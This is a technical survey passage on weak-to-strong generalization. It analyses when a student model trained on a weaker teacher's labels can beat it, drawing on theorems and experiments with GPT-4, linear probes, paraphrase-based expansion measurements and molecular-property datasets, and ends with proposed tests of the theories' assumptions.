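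$$\max(0,\,1.1x_1+1.1x_2)+\max(0,\,-0.5x_1-1.1x_2)-1.1$$

gives exactly the teacher's answer to all four possible inputs.

| Student | What it learns | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the inputs | $0.3x_1$ | 1.09 |
| Two suitable ReLU units, fixed | $0.8x_1x_2+0.15x_1+0.15x_2$ | 0.085 |
| Two ReLU units, trained to a perfect fit | $0.8x_1x_2+0.3x_1$ | 0.13 |

Trainable features bring the truth within reach, but they do the same for the teacher's mistakes.

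Training the features doesn't always help. When all the inputs change sign, the output of a tanh network without bias terms also changes sign but $x_1x_2$ does not, so no such network can learn any of $x_1x_2$, however wide it is. ReLU networks without biases can express $x_1x_2$ but fail on the product of three inputs for a similar reason. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* shows that, for inputs on a sphere, ReLU networks without biases miss polynomial components of odd degree three and above, and tanh networks without biases miss those of every even degree. A generic bias restores every degree. A component that both the teacher and the student lack adds equally to their errors, so it doesn't affect which of them has the lower error.

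Once a network with a linear final layer has converged, the exact condition applies to its final features. But the student's output is a weighted sum of those features, so the truth can always be linearly decoded from them with an error no larger than the student's own. If the student beats its teacher, the truth can therefore be decoded from these features more accurately than the teacher predicts it. The harder question is what the representation must contain before training on weak labels begins.

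### Easy features from the teacher, hard ones from pretraining

Moniri and Hassani study a truth with an easy part and a hard part,

$$y=\sigma_e(x\cdot\beta_e)+\sigma_h(x\cdot\beta_h),$$

where $x$ is a Gaussian input and $\beta_e$ and $\beta_h$ are perpendicular directions. They compare it to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are simple but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard to acquire but useful in many tasks.

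The information exponent, which is the degree of a function's lowest-degree trend, measures the difficulty of each part. When $z$ is Gaussian, the exponent is 1 for $z$, 2 for $z^2-1$ and 3 for $z^3-3z$, which has no linear or quadratic trend. The easy part has an exponent of 1 and the hard part has a higher one.

Both models are two-layer networks that take a single gradient step on the first layer. From a random start, that step moves the hidden units mainly along the average of $y\,x$, which for Gaussian inputs is

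$$E[y\,x]=E[\sigma_e'(z)]\,\beta_e+E[\sigma_h'(z)]\,\beta_h,$$

with $z$ a standard Gaussian variable. The second coefficient is zero whenever the hard part's exponent is above 1, so the teacher learns the easy direction and misses the hard one. The student starts with the hard direction already in its first layer, as if from pretraining. The teacher's labels have a linear trend along $\beta_e$, and after one step on them the student's weights are aligned with both directions.

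This theorem is about weights and doesn't compare the two models' errors. It measures alignment by multiplying the whole weight matrix by a direction and taking the length of the result. Random initial weights already give a positive length for every direction, so the theorem seems informative only if we apply it to what the gradient step and pretraining add.

More importantly, a decodable truth does not make up for information missing from the teacher's labels. Suppose the truth is $(1,1)$, where the coordinates are weights on an easy feature and a hard feature that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The teacher has learned only the easy feature and is at $(0.9,\,0)$, with an error of 1.01. The student has both features, so the truth is decodable, but if it trains its final layer to convergence on the teacher's labels, it also ends up at $(0.9,\,0)$. By contrast, a student that starts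 at $(0,1)$ after pretraining and moves only halfway to the teacher reaches $(0.45,\,0.5)$, with an error of 0.55. It beats the teacher because its answers already used the hard feature and training stopped before that use was lost. Moniri and Hassani warn that training too long on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard direction.

Their student knows the hard direction exactly, unlike the one in the feature-elicitation model of Awano and Suzuki.

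### How much the starting point matters

Yao and colleagues analyse a student that is a single unit and has to find one direction in a high-dimensional space. The truth is $f(v\cdot x)$, the teacher is $f(w\cdot x)$, and the student trains its own direction. All three directions are vectors of length 1. The function $f$ has an information exponent of at least 3, so the truth, like the product, is uncorrelated with every input, and a student linear in the inputs would learn nothing.

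A simple case shows why the initial representation need not decode the truth. Let the inputs vary equally in all directions, and let $f(z)=(z^3-3z)/\sqrt6$, which has variance 1. If two directions have a correlation (a dot product) of $c$, the outputs of their units have a correlation of $c^3$, and the average squared difference between them is $2-2c^3$. Suppose that

- the teacher's direction has a correlation of 0.9 with the true one, so its error is 0.54,
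- the student starts at a correlation of 0.8, and
- the two are off in perpendicular directions.

With the unit frozen, the best final layer leaves the student with an error of $1-0.8^6\approx0.74$. A frozen student can't beat this teacher because it can't decode enough of the truth. But if the student turns its unit halfway towards the teacher, its correlation with the truth rises to 0.917 and its error falls to 0.46.

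In this example, training on weak labels turns the student's unit straight towards the teacher's. On the way it passes closer to the truth than the teacher is exactly when

$$\text{start}\cdot\text{truth}\ >\ (\text{start}\cdot\text{teacher})\,(\text{teacher}\cdot\text{truth}).$$

In this example, the two sides are 0.8 and $0.72\times0.9\approx0.65$. As under squared error with straight-line training, the student may start further from the truth than its teacher. A random start in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so both sides are close to zero. A student that starts this way can approach the teacher but has practically no chance of surpassing it.

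A randomly started student would also move very slowly. The pull towards the teacher is proportional to the squared correlation between student and teacher, and this square is 0.52 in the example but about 0.0001 for a random start in 10,000 dimensions. This is why such a student gets nowhere in the analysis by Yao and colleagues, where the number of examples is only proportional to the number of dimensions $d$. According to the literature that Awano and Suzuki review, standard training on one example at a time needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples when the exponent $k$ is above 2. With $k=3$ and 1,000 dimensions, that is on the order of a million examples. Transforming the labels first can reduce the number to about $d$ for polynomial functions. A random start therefore means that the student needs more examples, not that it can't learn, although in the single-unit model the extra labels would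 only let it match its teacher.

Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. This gives the student a good start if that direction stands out enough to detect and lies close enough to the truth. The second condition can't be established from unlabelled data, and it closely resembles the assumption behind early stopping and benign overfitting that the truth lies in directions where the inputs vary a lot.

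Their main theorem covers a student that starts inside a region where every direction has a correlation of at least $\tau$ with the truth. It also requires a limit on the teacher's bias $\phi$, the largest difference between the average gradients that weak and true labels produce:

$$\phi\ \le\ \mu\sqrt{\frac{1-\tau}{2}},$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly true labels pull the student back towards the truth. If the learning rate is also small enough, the student very probably stays in the region. The bound on its expected squared distance from the truth falls from $2-2\tau$ towards

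$$\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}+\text{a term proportional to the learning rate}.$$

This does not guarantee a gain, because for a teacher inside the region, the student's bound is at least twice the teacher's squared distance from the truth.

The provable region is also tiny. For three example functions, it extends 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the true direction, depending on the function, while a random start is about 90 degrees away. In simulations, Yao and colleagues found a usable region of about 50 degrees.

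Their other simulations are better evidence of gain than the theorem. They used 200 dimensions and a teacher whose correlation with the truth was 0.5. A student that started with a correlation of 0.1 never beat the teacher. Students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 did, but they were ahead from the beginning. A student that started at 0.4, behind the teacher, overtook it when the learning rate was suitable, and the weak labels must have supplied that improvement. With long training, the students' errors drifted back towards the teacher's.

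### Frozen, pretrained and untrained students

How much decodability a student needs thus depends on what training can change:

| Student | Must its initial features decode the truth? |
|---|---|
| Features frozen, squared error | Only up to the teacher's error; fully, for a guarantee that covers every teacher |
| Trained end to end from a good start | No, but the start must carry information about the truth that the teacher lacks |
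| Trained from scratch | No, but the data or the architecture must supply that information |

The last row is based on Oh and colleagues, whose student starts from random Gaussian weights and learns the hard patterns from inputs that also contain an easy one. Those inputs help this student as pretraining helps the single-unit student. With a random start and equal variance in every direction, the single-unit student lacks such help and never noticeably outperforms its teacher.

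## What experiments show about the assumptions

The theorems do not establish whether real students start close enough to the truth, or whether the examples that real teachers mislabel have correctly labelled neighbours. Some experiments measure such an assumption directly. Others only check whether gain correlates with a quantity from a theorem, such as misfit, which is weaker evidence because the two can correlate for other reasons. On yes/no questions, gain can never exceed misfit, so students that hardly differ from their teachers will have small gains whichever theorem is right.

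### GPT-4 with a teacher at GPT-2's level

Burns and colleagues ran the first large test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language datasets turned into yes/no questions, chess puzzles solved by finding the best move, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred).

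| Task | Share of the performance gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

With GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at GPT-2's level, the student typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, though the median was about 25% with the smallest teacher. Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. Any assumption necessary for a student to beat its teacher must therefore have held in almost every setting, including reward modelling, where the gains were small.

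Those models are long out of date, and later work has found clearer failures, for example when Yao and colleagues tested students from early pretraining checkpoints in 2026.

GPT-4 may have seen similar questions, with answers, during pretraining, which could explain the OpenAI results. To rule this out, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on image labels from AlexNet, an older and weaker model. The classifier used features from DINO, a vision method that learns from images without labels. This student recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap, so a student can gain without having seen the answers in pretraining.

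Another experiment tested whether students already had the right concept for the task, as the latent-concept theorems assume. On seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as they did after fine-tuning on true labels, which makes the assumption plausible for them. Smaller models answered poorly when prompted, but they too generally beat their teachers after fine-tuning on the teachers' labels. A student therefore doesn't seem to need a concept that a short prompt can bring out in order to beat its teacher.

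In chess, some students with very weak teachers performed worse than the same model before fine-tuning. These students would fail the stricter standard that Somerstep and colleagues use, even when they beat their teachers.

### Imitation and early stopping

The students usually agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have repeated some of the teachers' mistakes. If a teacher is right on 80 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 88, they share at least 8 wrong answers.

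Over the range they tested, with limited fine-tuning data, Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students, although the larger ones had more capacity to represent them. Demski predicted the opposite trend, with a strong enough student learning to model a weak teacher's errors. The result doesn't favour any one family of theorems, because all of them give some reason why a student might find the truth easier to learn than the teacher's errors.

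The amount of training also mattered. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. It had not seen any example twice, so it can't have been memorizing examples through repetition. It must have been learning a pattern in the teacher's mistakes, much as the student in Medvedev and colleagues' model does when it trains for too long.

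Early stopping improved many students but was not necessary for their gain, since they mostly beat their teachers without it. Stopping at the best moment, which can be found only with true labels, added about 5 percentage points to the share of the gap recovered on reward modelling. On language tasks, it added 15 points compared with training to the end and 10 compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. When student and teacher were close in size, the student's accuracy usually kept rising throughout training.

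A change to the training objective gives stronger evidence that imitation was holding students back. Burns and colleagues replaced part of each weak label with the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on that answer rose to 75%. If the teacher gave "yes" a probability of 20% and the student leaned towards "yes", the target became 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 80%. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer mistakes. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also assumes that half of the answers in each batch should be "yes", which suits balanced datasets like theirs.

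### Linear probes before and after fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues used linear probes to test how much of the truth was linearly decodable. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations, in this case those of the last layer. Average accuracies on a subset of the language tasks were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, with true labels | 72% |
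| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels | 82% |

A linear probe on the pretrained model falls 10 points short of full fine-tuning, so the assumption that the truth can be fully decoded from the initial features looks false for many of these tasks. Fine-tuning on weak labels closes 60% of that gap, even though the labels contain mistakes.

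The 78% is also noticeably higher than the fine-tuned student's accuracy. The student's final features therefore contained information about the correct answers that its output layer, trained on weak labels, did not use. This suggests that many of the teacher's mistakes affected the student in the last step, from features to answers. However, a probe trained on a limited number of labels can understate what can be decoded from the features, and averages over tasks can't show whether any particular student met the condition for beating its teacher.

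### Measuring expansion with paraphrases

Lang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure a theorem's assumption. They used IMDb film reviews and the rule based on the words "incredible" and "horrible", which labels only about 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings.

To find a correctly labelled neighbour for a mislabelled review, such as a negative one that calls watching the film an incredible burden, they

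1. had a paraphrase model rewrite it without either of the two words,
2. had GPT-4 rewrite a random sentence so that it contained the word for the correct label, here "horrible", and
3. kept the result only if a classifier trained on true labels still assigned the original class.

The estimate of expansion is then

$$\frac{\text{share of mislabelled reviews whose paraphrase the student gets right}}{\text{share of correctly labelled reviews the student gets right}}.$$

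They calculated this for five students, each trained on a random 80% of the data, and took the lowest value.

| | Negative reviews (label 0) | Positive reviews (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's misfit, worst run | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error, worst run | 0.04 | 0.35 |

At these misfits, the sharper version of Theorem 4.1 guarantees a gain only if expansion is at least about 0.58 for negative reviews and 0.56 for positive ones. Measured expansion is well above the threshold for negative reviews and just below it for positive ones. The student's error fell on negative reviews and did not reliably fall on positive ones, which is consistent with the bound. But the result for positive reviews is less clear than the worst run implies. Averaged over the five runs, the student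 was right on 69.1% of positive reviews, compared with the teacher's 67.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

The close match between the bound and the outcome is only weak evidence that the bound can independently predict gain. If the student gives a review and its paraphrase the same answer, the numerator is the share of wrong labels that the student corrects, so the estimate already contains most of the result it is supposed to predict. Working backwards from the reported errors and misfits, assuming they come from the same run, gives actual ratios of about 0.89 and 0.53, close to the measured 0.85 and 0.50. The experiment mainly shows that the student treated paraphrases alike, which was not guaranteed.

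The search for the worst set is also very limited. The theorem requires expansion for every set that the student's class can generate, and five trained students generate only five such sets. Lang and colleagues prove that expansion measured on a sample can't exceed the true value by much if the sample is large compared with the complexity of the class, but their sample is too small to meet this condition. If they used IMDb's 25,000 test reviews, the rule mislabelled only about 110 negative and 165 positive reviews, while the embeddings have 768 dimensions.

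The computed bounds also leave out the term for reviews on which the student is not robust. Each percentage point of such reviews would raise the bound by about 0.3 points for negative reviews and 1.9 points for positive ones.

The experiment does not favour this theorem over the older one by Wei and colleagues. Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the opposite direction, from repeated mistakes to correctly labelled reviews, which a version of the older theorem requires. It was 0.17 for negative reviews, where that theorem requires 0.12, and 0.32 for positive reviews, where it requires 0.49. Each theorem's condition therefore holds for one class and fails for the other.

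On reviews the rule did not label, the worst errors were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, below the bounds of 37% and 33%.

All of this comes from a single dataset and an unusually crude teacher.

### Is the gain as large as the misfit?

On synthetic data, Charikar and colleagues found that gain closely matched misfit, even for some non-convex students. They also tested this on three real datasets of molecular properties. ESOL and FreeSolv concern how molecules behave in water, and Lipop concerns how readily they dissolve in fats. The student was a linear head on MolBERT, a pretrained network with 768 features. The teachers were much smaller networks with hidden layers of 8 to 96 units.

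In their plots, gain rises with misfit. But their theorem makes a stronger claim, that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. In the averages they report for eight teachers on each dataset, the student's error exceeds this bound in all 24 cases:

| Dataset | Student's error minus the bound |
|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| ESOL | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| FreeSolv | 0.1 to 6.5 |

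In five cases the bound is negative, which is impossible for a squared error. This doesn't refute the theorem, since these tests don't meet its conditions. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the extra error terms in Theorem 2 are not negligible. A shortage of data probably explains much of this. ESOL has about 1,100 molecules and FreeSolv about 640, so the student has roughly as many features as training examples. The bound comes closest to holding on Lipop, which has about 4,200 molecules.

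They also propose a practical use for the bound, which is to choose the teacher with the lowest value of error minus misfit. (This still takes some true labels, to measure the teacher's error.) The rule picked the best of the eight teachers on Lipop and ESOL but not on FreeSolv. A simpler rule is to choose the largest teacher, and their numbers allow a comparison. In a rank correlation, 1 means that a rule orders the teachers exactly by their students' errors, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated:

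| Dataset | Error minus misfit | Teacher's size |
|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ESOL | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| FreeSolv | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Size does better than misfit on two of the three datasets. These differences are uncertain because each dataset has only eight teachers, but these results show little sign that misfit helps much in choosing a teacher.

However, a larger model can learn worse features than a smaller one. In another synthetic test, Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The two-layer teacher then learned better features than the eight-layer student, and the student did worse than its teacher. This fits the theorem, which requires that the student's features can express the true function but sets no condition on their number or depth.

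Mulgund and Pabbaraju ran the corresponding test for classification. GPT-2 labelled examples from four language datasets for three larger GPT-2 models, and AlexNet labelled images for two stronger vision models. They trained only the final heads, using the reversed KL objective. On all four language datasets, larger students had a higher misfit and a lower test loss. As in the molecular data, though, the gain was smaller than the misfit.

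Gain and misfit were closer to each other when the predictions of the best student trained on true labels were used in place of the truth. This substitution also changes what counts as success, because a student can move closer to those predictions without moving much closer to the truth.

### Predicting a student's error without labels

Xue and colleagues use the two models' representations to predict how well a student will do. Take a set of unlabelled inputs, and think of any set of answers to them as a pattern. Let $P_w$ be the projection onto the patterns that the teacher's main features can produce, and $P_s$ the same for the student, with both adjusted for regularization. Their predictor is

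$$\|P_s(I-P_w)\|,$$

which measures the largest pattern that the student could learn but the teacher could not. If the truth contains that pattern, the teacher leaves it out of the labels, and the student inherits the omission.

In the earlier example, the student's main feature was the true label $y$ and the teacher's was $\sqrt{0.6}\,y+\sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$. The square of the predictor is then $1-0.6=0.4$, which is an upper limit on the student's error of 0.16. A second version of the predictor, $\|P_s(I-P_w)P_s\|$, equals 0.4, and its square is exactly the student's error.

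They tested the predictor in three settings, each with one student and many teachers:

| Student | Teachers | Task | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Molecular properties | Final head |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Language | Final head |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Language | Whole model |

The predictor correlated strongly with the student's error in all three. The last result is the most interesting because the theory assumes fixed features, and fine-tuning changed all of Qwen-7B's weights. Xue and colleagues used the pretrained models' activations across all layers as a stand-in for fixed features, after finding that the last layer alone worked less well. Among teachers with up to 8,000 activation dimensions, the number of dimensions predicted poorly, so their measure captures more than size.

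However, these tests measure the student's error, not its gain over the teacher. The predictor gets smaller as the teacher can produce more patterns, and better teachers tend to have better students anyway. With a perfect teacher, the student would also be perfect and the gain would be zero. The results support the claim that students inherit errors their own features can express, but a test of gain would have to compare the student's error with the teacher's. The method also has two adjustable settings, a cut-off for the main features and the regularization strength, and it would no longer be label-free if they were tuned against true errors.

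The error formula of Dong and colleagues depends on the overlap between the two models' features, where the student inherits the teacher's noise. They measure this overlap by the correlation dimension, which is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two feature subspaces. Under their assumptions, this equals the sum of the squared correlations between matched pairs of features, after a change of coordinates that makes each model's features uncorrelated. If there are two matched pairs, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, the models share $0.81+0.09=0.9$ dimensions. This form compares the features' values on the same inputs, so the models can have different widths.

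The formula assumes that each model's relevant features fill a low-dimensional space. Dong and colleagues base this assumption on Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021), who found that fine-tuning often needs surprisingly few dimensions and that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer. But the variances of real features usually shrink quickly without reaching zero, so any measured dimension depends on a cut-off or a penalty.

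The prediction that similar models should gain less from each other has some independent support. Dong and colleagues cite extensive experiments by Goel and colleagues (2025), who found a strong negative correlation between the similarity of two models and how well weak-to-strong training worked. These experiments test the trend, but they don't show that the teachers' errors came mainly from noise, which the formula also assumes.

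### Choosing examples and teachers

Several groups have used the theories to choose the student's training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* proposes finding training examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. Oh and colleagues' theorem also depends on such examples. Their share of the data is called the overlap density, and a higher density should lead to a larger gain for the student.

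Nobody can see the patterns in a real text, so a method has to infer them from how the models behave. The examples it selects may be useful for some other reason, such as having more accurate weak labels. A fair comparison would vary only the overlap and keep the number of examples and the teacher's accuracy on them fixed.

Li and Cai prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that equally accurate teachers can have very different students, which is a reason to consider more than accuracy when choosing a teacher. But real candidates are often not equally accurate. The largest teacher was the best choice on two of the three molecular datasets and the third best on the other. When candidates differ a lot in quality, the better teacher will usually be the better choice. The location of a teacher's errors should matter more when candidates are about equally accurate, so selection methods need to be tested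 on such candidates.

### Measurements still missing on large language models

Several assumptions seem to have no published measurement on a large language model fine-tuned end to end. Existing methods can test most of these assumptions, given true labels for a held-out set.

Lang and colleagues measured expansion for a linear classifier on fixed embeddings. For a fine-tuned language model, one could estimate it using sets generated by other students before looking at the student in question. A better test would be to intervene on the training data by removing the correctly labelled paraphrases of half the teacher's mistakes and replacing them with unrelated examples that the teacher also labels correctly. If expansion explains the gain, the student should correct fewer mistakes in that half than in the other. It should also give consistent answers across paraphrases, which is easy to check.

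The convex-class proof requires that the student can move its predictions a small step directly towards the truth. To test this, one can continue training a finished student on targets that lie 5% or 10% of the way from its own predictions to the true answers, then check whether it matches those targets on new inputs. If it does, its misfit (its disagreement with the teacher) should not have fallen. If the misfit has fallen, the original training had not minimized it. For a student trained with squared error, one can also calculate the cross term directly and check whether it is negative.

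Early stopping and benign overfitting both help when the truth lies mostly in directions that the student learns quickly and the teacher's errors lie mostly in other directions. To test this assumption, one can compute the gradients of the model's output with respect to its weights on a few thousand inputs, use them to estimate the directions and their learning speeds, and then measure how much of the true answers and of the teacher's errors lies in each direction. If the fastest 100 directions contained 90% of the variation in the true answers but only 20% of the teacher's squared error, the assumption would look realistic. If they contained 90% of both, early stopping would remove little of the teacher's error.

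Somerstep and colleagues assume that the student treats weak examples in a prompt as independent evidence for one concept. If so, the log-odds of the right concept over a rival should grow in proportion to the number of examples. One could test this with two personas that the model can already imitate, using a weak model to write the examples and measuring the log-odds after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 of them. Adding errors that resemble the rival persona should slow the growth and, with enough errors, reverse it.

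Dong and colleagues assume that most of the teacher's error comes from its particular training sample, and Xu and colleagues assume that the student matches an average over possible teachers. Fine-tuning 20 copies of a teacher on different samples would help test both assumptions. If averaging the copies' predictions removes most of their error, then most of that error came from the particular samples. If a student trained on one copy's labels ends up closer to the average of all 20 than to its own teacher, it is averaging roughly as Xu and colleagues assume.

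Shrinkage-optimality is the easiest assumption to test. A researcher can subtract the average answer from both the teacher's predictions and the true answers, multiply the teacher's predictions by factors between 0 and 1, and see whether any factor lowers the squared error. The researcher can then repeat the test with the student's predictions and the weak labels. If scaling down lowers the error in either case, Medvedev and colleagues' quadratic limit doesn't apply to that pair of models.
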